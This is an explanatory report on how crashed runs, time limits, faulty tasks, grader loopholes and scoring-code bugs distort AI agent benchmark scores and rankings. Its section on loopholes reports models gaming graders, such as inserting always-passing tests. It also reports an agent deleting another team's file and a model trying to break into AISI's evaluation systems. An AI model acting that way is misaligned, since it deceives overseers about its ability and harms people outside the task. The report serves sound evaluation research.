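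Evaluators sometimes loosen time limits and repair tasks together, which hides the effect of each change. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web summary of results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes runs with four-hour limits and the repairs from version 2.1. With both changes, Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Mythos Preview stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8, but readers can't tell from these scores how much of the gains came from the extra time.

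A longer time limit can raise the pass rate by at most the share of runs that timed out. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, stopped every run after five hours. Only 3.8% of runs hit that limit, ranging from about 1% with lightweight scaffolds to 5.7% with the OpenClaw scaffold, so more time could raise OpenClaw's pass rate by at most 5.7 points. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw passed 21.1% of the tasks. If its timed-out runs would have passed at that same rate, the limit lowered its score by about 1.2 points. Adding those points to OpenClaw's score alone would move it above the next configuration, at 22.0%, but not above the two at 23.0% and 24.0%.

 

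Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a newer set of challenges from the same maintainers with no limits on time, processor or memory, which removes this source of error but also stops rewarding agents for working quickly.

### What to do with a crashed run

An evaluator can count a crashed run as a failure, exclude it or run it again. The right choice depends on how often the crashed runs would have passed, which the evaluator can't observe.

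Suppose 6% of runs crash and 60% of the completed ones pass. If crashes happen at random, the true score is 60%. Excluding the crashed runs gives 60%, while counting them as failures gives 56.4%. Now suppose crashes mostly happen on attempts that would have failed anyway, so that only 10% of the crashed runs would have passed. The true score is then 57%. Counting crashes as failures still gives 56.4%, which is close, while excluding them gives 60%, three points too high. Anthropic's strict setting resembled the second case more than the first.

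Rerunning crashed attempts gives every task its full number of results, so tasks that crash often don't count for less in the average. But it can still inflate an agent's score. If an agent crashes whenever it picks an approach that uses a lot of memory and passes whenever it picks one that uses little, repeated retries will discard the crashed attempts until one passes.

The number of lost runs can be large. To break down the causes of failure, Buchanan and colleagues kept only attempts that ended in a pass, a completed wrong answer or an agent timeout. They filtered out roughly 27% of attempts, including those with login errors, provider interruptions and crashed containers. That is sensible for studying what agents do wrong, but it would leave wide uncertainty in a score. If 60% of the remaining attempts passed, the pass rate across all attempts could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending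 on how the missing ones would have ended.

Most published rules are meant to separate crashes the agent caused from those it didn't. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, separates them by whether the agent had started work. Its evaluators retry runs that fail before then and don't score the failures. They score everything afterwards, so an agent can't get a retry by wrecking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt gets zero.

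Blame is harder to assign for memory kills and timeouts. Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their memory as infrastructure errors, while *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, counts them as agent failures. Either can be right, depending on the limit. We learn little about an agent from a kill caused by a one-second spike at a limit with no headroom, but an agent that fills a generous container has made a mistake. Papers also treat timeouts differently. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents retrieve stored skills, counts them as failures, while *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal computers, retries them. Retrying gives an agent that hangs another chance, which an agent that answers wrongly doesn't get.

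A failed call to a model can also look like the agent's behaviour. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain, the software treated each failed call as a decision to order nothing and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls for a DeepSeek model and eight for GPT-6 Luna. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and stopped once the researchers stayed within it. Seven of the DeepSeek failures remained in the next round, because the model had used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Excluding all failed calls would therefore have corrected for the request limit but also hidden a real weakness in the DeepSeek model.

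*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the vision service went offline, the agent correctly replied that vision was down, and the grader marked the episode as a failure. The researchers now treat any episode with such a connection error as inconclusive, whatever its outcome. If evaluators rerun only the failed episodes and keep the lucky passes, they inflate the score.

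Evaluators should fix the rule for choosing runs before they see any scores. *Accelerate Bench* lost 341 runs to API and infrastructure failures while collecting 768 scored ones, which left plenty of room to select favourable results. Its researchers chose runs by completion time and status, never by score. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each original run beside its replacement and lists the reruns for each configuration, so readers can check whether one agent got more reruns than another.

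When few runs are missing, how they are counted hardly affects the overall score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments. The 11 missing runs could change the overall pass rate by about half a percentage point at most, although they could matter more if they all belonged to one small comparison. When more runs are missing, an evaluator can compute the score twice, counting every missing run first as a failure and then as a pass. If the conclusion holds both times, the evaluator doesn't need to determine why each run crashed.

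### Leaderboard gaps below three points

Anthropic advises doubting score gaps below three points between unmatched setups. It bases this judgement on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, which varied by just under two points across the moderate range of resource settings, and on ordinary statistical uncertainty, which adds another one or two points.

Later results give the advice some support. Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and the harder version 3.0. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, five were less than three points apart on version 2.1, and three of those five changed order on version 3.0. None of the ten pairs with wider gaps changed order. The two versions contain different tasks, so a changed order doesn't prove that the version 2.1 order was wrong, and one of the three reversals rests on a difference of 0.3 points.

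A three-point threshold is too strict for some comparisons and far too lenient for others. On SWE-bench, increasing memory fivefold changed scores by only 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench, switching scaffolds under a fixed time limit changed them by up to 29.9 points. A five-point lead therefore means little if the two agents had different time limits, or if one used a much slower scaffold and the claim is about the models' underlying ability.

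A small gap between two models' scores can also be due to chance, even when their setups match. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, plus or minus 2.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9%, plus or minus 2.5. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty on the gap is about 3.3 points, so a three-point lead would fall within it. A task-by-task comparison might narrow that range.

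Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the submission guide for Terminal-Bench 2.1, prohibits custom time limits and resource overrides and requires at least five attempts per task. These rules address the largest differences that an evaluator can set by hand. But providers' servers still differ in speed, and an agent on a slow server can run out of time on tasks it would otherwise have finished.

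## Judging faulty tasks and tests: changed scores and changed rankings

An agent with plenty of memory and time can still fail a task it has solved if the tests check something different from what the instruction describes. Each fault of this kind usually affects only one task, so the share of faulty tasks limits how much these faults can change a score. Auditors found faults in a sixth to a third of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though experts had carefully screened SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 before release.

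### Four common faults

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from fixes that programmers made to open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. Programmers wrote many of those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of tests that are stricter than the instruction. In the task pylint-4551, a model must make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a function that was added in the original repair but is not mentioned in the instruction. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error before the tests check any of its work.

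Tests can also check work that nobody requested. In the task sympy-18199, the original programmer fixed three problems in one mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the instruction describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task overfull-hbox, a broken environment left the grader with no reference to compare results against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. Buchanan and colleagues report that the task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

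A task can also break after release when something it depends on changes. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, includes tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that by 2025, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, URLs or functions. Many of the graders relied on page elements that had moved or disappeared.

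Strict tests, tests of unrequested work and outdated dependencies mostly cause false failures, while weak tests cause false passes.

### Errors that researchers measured in 2025

Zhu and colleagues estimated how far such faults had moved scores on several benchmarks. Their numbers describe the versions and agents of 2025.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the requests that are impossible on purpose | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
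| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, which tests web browsing | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a judge model accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
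| CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

For an impossible request, the τ-bench grader checks that the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes. Such an agent scores 38%. An active agent can pass these tasks by correctly refusing or fail them by granting the request, so its score isn't necessarily inflated by 38 points. Someone would have to read its attempts to learn how many of its passes were undeserved.

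The OSWorld estimate of a 28-point error assumes that the agent, UI-TARS, should have passed practically all of the broken tasks, which make up 13 of the section's 46 tasks (28.3%). It is safer to treat 28 points as an upper limit.

On CVE-Bench, one type of attack makes a database pause only if the attacker's guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. Zhu and colleagues corrected this grader and closed a shortcut that let agents contact a forbidden server directly, which lowered success rates by another 10%.

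### The ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of the original tasks each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

Its researchers ran the company's o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The faults were overly strict tests in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, tests of unrequested work in 18.8%, and other problems in 5.1%.

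That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model can legitimately pass them, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, so further progress could add at most 2.7 points. On the same assumption, it had solved about 97% of the sound tasks, and roughly 86% of its recorded failures were on broken ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers had identified as almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the instruction doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This information came from Django's published release notes, and it allowed the model to meet the unstated requirement.

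OpenAI then tested more widely for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task, adjusting its approach over up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instruction for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text pattern that the repair had introduced.

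Because a model can pass broken tasks from memory, it can score above the 83.6% ceiling, and a score just below the ceiling is ambiguous. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If all 400 are among the 418 sound tasks, it has solved 96% of the sound tasks and has 18 left. If 31 of the 400 are among the 82 broken tasks, it has solved only 369 sound ones, or 88%, and has 49 left.

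Faulty tests also make comparisons less fair when some models have seen more of the answers than others. If a test expects a specific function name, a model that remembers the name passes, while an equally able model that writes a good repair without knowing it fails. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to succeed, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

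### Broken tasks on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that too. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code and inspect the project then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own judgements before they saw the automated analysis.

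The agents and their supervisor judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least ten points' worth of tasks that reviewers considered broken. Weak tests explain some of those passes, because tasks with weak tests count as broken but are easier to pass than they should be. The agents judged weak tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. If only the other broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 76.7% by the agents' count and 75.3% by the engineers', which are both still below the best model's score.

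The best model therefore passed at least 26 to 37 tasks whose faults should have made them harder. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original repairs. OpenAI searched for memorised answers and found some cases on SWE-Bench Pro, but they were much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% gives a reliable maximum score only if the auditors record which faults make a task impossible and which make it too easy.

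### Why auditors should also check passes

OpenAI chose 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks to review because o3 often failed them. This is an efficient way to find false failures, since a task that a model solves consistently is unlikely to be impossible. But it is a poor way to find false passes, because weak tests tend to raise pass rates, and tasks with high pass rates were more likely to be among the 362 that OpenAI's engineers didn't review.

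*UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) examined whether SWE-bench's tests are good enough to catch wrong repairs. It found that agents could pass without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. Zhu and colleagues report that these incorrect passes made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrong.

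In SWE-bench Verified, 26 tasks (5.2%) had weak tests, so these tests could have inflated a score by at most 5.2 points. Because many entries had nearly the same score, that was enough to put about 12 of 50 entries in the wrong place.

An auditor who reviews only failures will find only corrections that raise scores. On SWE-bench Verified, correcting the 82 faulty tasks could add up to 16.4 points to a model's score, while correcting the 26 tasks with weak tests could remove up to 5.2. Reporting only the first figure would make models look more underrated than they are. Auditors can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of passes along with the failures.

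Weak tests are also harder to recognise than overly strict ones. A reviewer can often show that a test is too strict by finding a correct solution among the failed attempts, but showing that it is too weak requires finding or inventing a wrong solution that passes. This may be partly why OpenAI's engineers blamed weak tests on SWE-Bench Pro more than twice as often as its AI agents did.

### Repairing a third of Terminal-Bench

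Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives more direct evidence of how faults affect scores, because Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and ran 19 agents (each a model paired with a scaffold) on both the old and new versions. In 16 of the repaired tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. Twelve depended on software, data or websites that had changed, and eight had environment faults such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

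Faults in 28 tasks could in principle move a score by 31.5 points. The largest actual gain after the repairs was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, according to the maintainers' release note. Averaged over all the agents, changes on the repaired tasks raised the score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 points.

Five tasks were responsible for most of the change:

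| Task | Pass rate before repair | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |

The task polyglot-c-py asks for a single program that works in both C and Python. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) that its tests also required the folder to contain only the source file, a requirement the instruction didn't mention. An agent failed if it compiled its program to check that it worked and left the compiled copy in the folder, even though most agents were able to do the task.

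Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, which lowered the average score by 0.6 points. Some of these drops are small enough to be chance, but others came from stricter grading, as on overfull-hbox. A maintainer who repaired only the tasks that agents reported problems with would probably have missed the tasks that needed stricter grading.

Repairs also involve judgement. When the tests require something the instruction leaves out, a maintainer can add the requirement to the instruction or relax the tests. The Chinese AI company Z.ai usually added it in its own corrected version of the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the tests, because stating what the tests check for can give away part of the solution. Both methods remove the false failures, but they can leave tasks of different difficulty and so produce different corrected scores.

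The repairs helped strong agents most. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when a broken one becomes solvable. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, scored even lower after the repairs. The faults had therefore made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

The effect was uneven among strong agents too. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the overall pattern predicted and climbed three places, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold gained less than predicted. In separate runs with much longer time limits, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired version than on the old one. That moved it ahead of GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed.

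### What a rank correlation of 0.958 can hide

Buchanan and colleagues summarise the effect on the order of the agents with a rank correlation of 0.958. This statistic, Spearman's ρ, compares two rankings of the same agents. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each agent moved. With 19 agents, the denominator n(n² − 1) is 6,840, so even many small moves barely lower the result.

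| Change among 19 agents | Sum of d² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The top two agents swap places | 2 | 0.998 |
| The leader falls to fourth | 12 | 0.989 |
| Nine separate neighbouring pairs swap, including the top two | 18 | 0.984 |
| The change from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 | About 48 | 0.958 |

A ranking of 19 agents contains 18 comparisons between neighbours. If nine separate pairs of neighbours swapped places, half of those comparisons would be reversed, and using the old ranking to choose between two neighbours would be no better than tossing a coin. The correlation between the old and new rankings would still be 0.984. The actual correlation for Terminal-Bench is lower, and its entire 95% interval (0.881 to 0.979) is below 0.984.

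The correlation also depends on which agents are compared. Swapping the top two gives 0.998 among 19 agents but 0.90 among only the best five. Adding agents clearly weaker than the leaders raises the correlation without making the order of the leaders any more reliable.

A high rank correlation supports a broad claim, such as that agents near the top of the list are generally better than those near the bottom. Buchanan and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and warn that comparisons between agents ranked close together can depend on the version of the benchmark. To compare two particular agents, a reader needs both agents' scores before and after the repair.

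Even then, chance rather than the repair may have caused a swap in rankings. Comparing two sets of runs on the unrepaired version would show how much reordering chance alone produces.

### Deleting suspect tasks

Deleting suspect tasks and recalculating scores is quicker than repairing the tasks. Wang and colleagues built an AI auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, that reads a task's instruction, files and tests and reports possible faults. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including many that aren't agentic. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for a major issue, which makes a task unsolvable, and another 15.1% for minor issues only. The share flagged for major issues was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use, and 42.2% for benchmarks of safety and alignment.

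Some of these reports are wrong. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, from 12 leading benchmarks, and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. When the auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified. The auditor also misses faults. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, or 17 counting partial matches.

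Wang and colleagues then removed flagged tasks from two public leaderboards. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Deleting any group of hard tasks raises scores, so a rise like that doesn't prove that the deleted tasks were broken. Suppose a model passes 75 of 100 tasks, and an auditor flags 20, of which the model had failed 13. Deleting those 20 leaves 68 passes out of 80, and the score rises from 75% to 85% whether the 13 failures were the grader's fault or the model's. An auditor that reads failed attempts might flag hard tasks too readily. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that their auditor also flagged many tasks that the agents had passed. That makes this bias less likely to explain the whole rise, but repairing a task and running it again gives better evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 28 repairs raised the average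 by less than half as much as deleting all the flagged tasks did, though the two results came from different sets of agents.

On SWE-bench Verified, deleting every flagged task left the top three entries in the same order, but others moved by up to eight places. Sonar's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 15th (74.8%) to seventh (88.0%), while the developer agent from the software company EPAM fell from fifth (76.8%) to 13th (87.5%). After the deletion, all 12 entries from fourth to 15th place were within 0.8 points of each other, a difference of fewer than four tasks, so small differences in score were enough to produce an eight-place move.

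When Wang and colleagues deleted only tasks with major issues, SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about five points and most entries moved by at most two places. Rankings changed more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where some entries moved by five places when only tasks with major issues were deleted and by seven when all flagged tasks were deleted. GPT-5.5 with the Codex scaffold stayed first in both cases.

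In these examples, the highest-ranked entries kept their places under both rules, but the order in the middle depended heavily on which tasks the auditor excluded. The rankings are therefore more reliable for identifying the leader than for choosing between the sixth and tenth entries. Excluding tasks also leaves fewer in the benchmark, so each remaining error or lucky pass has a larger effect on the score.

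### Correcting one model's results on CORE-Bench

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95% for two reasons, according to Kapoor (2025) in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading for this entry alone added the other 17 points.

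The benchmark's creators ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. When all three runs gave exactly the same result, the interval had no width, which made the number matching so rigid that even a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. Kapoor and his colleagues read Opus 4.5's answers to the eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

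The nine faulty tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark's 45, but nobody noticed the faults while agents were weak. The best accuracy was around 20% when the benchmark came out, and agents at that level rarely got far enough for a rounding rule to matter. Opus 4.5 often found correct methods that the creators hadn't expected, and the automatic grader rejected them. Kapoor recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand, since many remain unsolved because of the grading.

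On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, however, only the top entry has a manually checked score. Opus 4.5 is listed at 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual checking, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2% in the same scaffold. Some of Sonnet's failures may also have been grading errors, so the 33-point gap between 95.5% and 62.2% may overstate Opus 4.5's lead. If Sonnet was wrongly failed on all nine faulty tasks, its corrected score would be about 82%. Opus 4.5 is therefore safely ahead, but its lead could be from about 14 to 33 points.

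The scaffold affected the order of the models more than the grading did. With the benchmark's own scaffold, the older Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won by 78% to 42%, before any grades were corrected. Correcting the grading but keeping both models in the original scaffold would not have revealed the scaffold's effect.

### Loopholes that some models use more than others

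A task that rejects correct work lowers the score of any model that submits such work. A loophole, which lets a model pass without doing the task, inflates a model's score only if the model finds and uses it. The same code can therefore be harmless for one model and greatly inflate the score of the next.

Some loopholes expose the answer. KernelBench once left correct results in the graphics chip's memory, where a program could read them. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have. Other loopholes let the agent change the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files without knowing the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could insert a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the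 jobs.

The number of points a loophole adds depends on three rates:

inflation = f × u × (1 − h)

Here f is the share of tasks with the loophole, u is the share of attempts on those tasks that successfully use it, and h is the share of those successful attempts that would have passed without it. When h is high, closing the loophole changes the score little. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task fix-git, for example, leftover installation files let agents cheat. After the repair, the pass rate fell only from 98.3% to 95.0%, because nearly every agent could do the task without cheating.

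Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

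Suppose that a fifth of a benchmark's tasks have a loophole, that models use it at the rates Gray Swan measured, and that half of the attempts that use it would have passed anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain less than 0.1 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 6.3, so if the two models were equally able, their scores would still differ by about six points.

These rates may not apply to another benchmark, partly because Gray Swan also counts actions that break a rule without fooling a grader. In one of its scenarios, Faisal writes, an agent supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. The numbers are good evidence that models exploit opportunities at very different rates, but much weaker evidence of how often a given model would exploit a particular flaw.

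Loopholes can matter more as models improve. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including shortcuts that exploit flaws in the grader. More capable models may also succeed at tricks that weaker models try but fail to carry out.

But more capable models don't necessarily try to cheat more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear relation between the rate and the model's ability. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more. The analysis covered five models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so it could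 easily have missed a moderate trend. The variation among Google's models also suggests that ability alone doesn't determine the rate. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a loophole that was harmless with the last model will be harmless with the next, whether or not the new model is more capable.

Broken tasks can make cheating more likely to affect scores, because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating. AISI once misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept looking for a way around the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. If the model had found the hidden code needed to pass, the grader would have marked the task as solved.

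## Judging errors in scoring code and stored results

A benchmark can report wrong scores even if its tasks are sound and no agent cheats. Separate code controls when the grader runs, what the pipeline stores and how it adds up the results, and an error in that code usually produces a score that looks normal.

The clearest evidence comes from *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, a November 2026 audit by Yangze Liu of Shandong University. Liu checked two public leaderboards using only their published files, without running any agents or calling any models. The two were the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL is an unlikely place to find such errors because Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built its shared evaluation pipeline partly to eliminate common implementation bugs, as they describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*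 (2026). They also released the logs of all 21,730 agent runs.

### A grader that ran half the time

HAL ran τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to this benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for several benchmarks. On HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini with high reasoning scored 56% with Tool-Calling, ranking first, and 18% with the Generalist, ranking 24th.

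Liu focused on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the booking database. Nine models ran with both scaffolds. The Generalist scored 13 points lower on average, and lower for eight of the nine models. At first sight, this suggests that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate than a specialised one.

τ-bench computes a result only when an episode (one complete attempt at a task) formally ends. That can happen in two ways. The agent can call a tool that closes the case, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer can answer a message with a stop marker. Tool-Calling nearly always reached one of these endings. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop marker, so the episode never formally ends and the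 grader never checks the database. The pipeline then stores a zero, as it would for a wrong booking.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist's remaining episodes ended after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so it hadn't run out of steps.

Liu replayed the agent's saved actions in a copy of the booking system and applied τ-bench's own rule to the outcome. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's barely moved, and the 13-point gap became a tie. (The Generalist's figures include Claude Opus 4, which never ran with Tool-Calling. For the nine shared models, the published rates work out at about 0.28 and 0.41.)

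To check that the replay worked, Liu ran it on episodes the grader had already scored. Replaying only the agent's own actions reproduced the stored result for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist mismatches were stored passes that failed in the replay, so 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

### Bounding the score from the graded share

A reader could have spotted the problem without any logs if HAL had published the graded share, meaning the share of episodes that reached the grader. Out of every 100 Generalist episodes, about 51 reached the grader and 30 passed. Counting the other 49 first as failures and then as passes, as with crashed runs, puts the true score between 0.30 and 0.79:

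highest possible score = recorded score + (1 − graded share)

For Tool-Calling, the same calculation gives a range of only 0.41 to 0.43. That range lies well inside the Generalist's, so readers could not tell from the published scores which scaffold was better.

Excluding the ungraded episodes would also have given a wrong answer. The Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes (30 of 51) but only about 27% of its ungraded ones (13 of 49), which makes the corrected overall rate 43%. The graded episodes weren't a random sample, because how a conversation ends depends partly on the task and on how the attempt went.

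Evaluators rarely publish the number needed for this calculation. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026; a different Liu) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, and others silently scored them as failures.

The number of missing repairs doesn't always affect which system scores higher. Masters and colleagues compared two scaffolds that ran the same GPT-4o model on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing repairs counted as failures and by 13.3 when the researchers excluded them. SWE-agent's 50 missing repairs could have added at most ten points to its score, so Agentless would have led even if all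 50 had been correct.

*MANGO Arena* similarly recommends that evaluators of simulations with several agents count the decisions an agent never made and report them separately from those it made.

### What the correction left open

The tie between the scaffolds is an average over nine models, and the individual results are less tidy.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
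|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, and only with Gemini 2.0 Flash did it go from trailing to leading. But five of the seven deficits are three points or less. Each model has between 40 and 82 Generalist episodes, so one episode changes the score by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and gaps that small don't show which scaffold is ahead. The two scaffolds are level on average because the Generalist's large leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset its deficits with the other models. The audit gives good reason to reject the claim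 that generality lowers scores by 13 points, but generality could still lower them by a few points.

The corrected scores also reflect the faults of τ-bench's grading rule. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The passes Liu recovered on these tasks are harder to dispute, because in all 23 episodes the agent had made the required change itself.

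HAL's page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Grading every episode tested both scaffolds on the same tasks but did not fix the flawed ones.

### Costs counted twice

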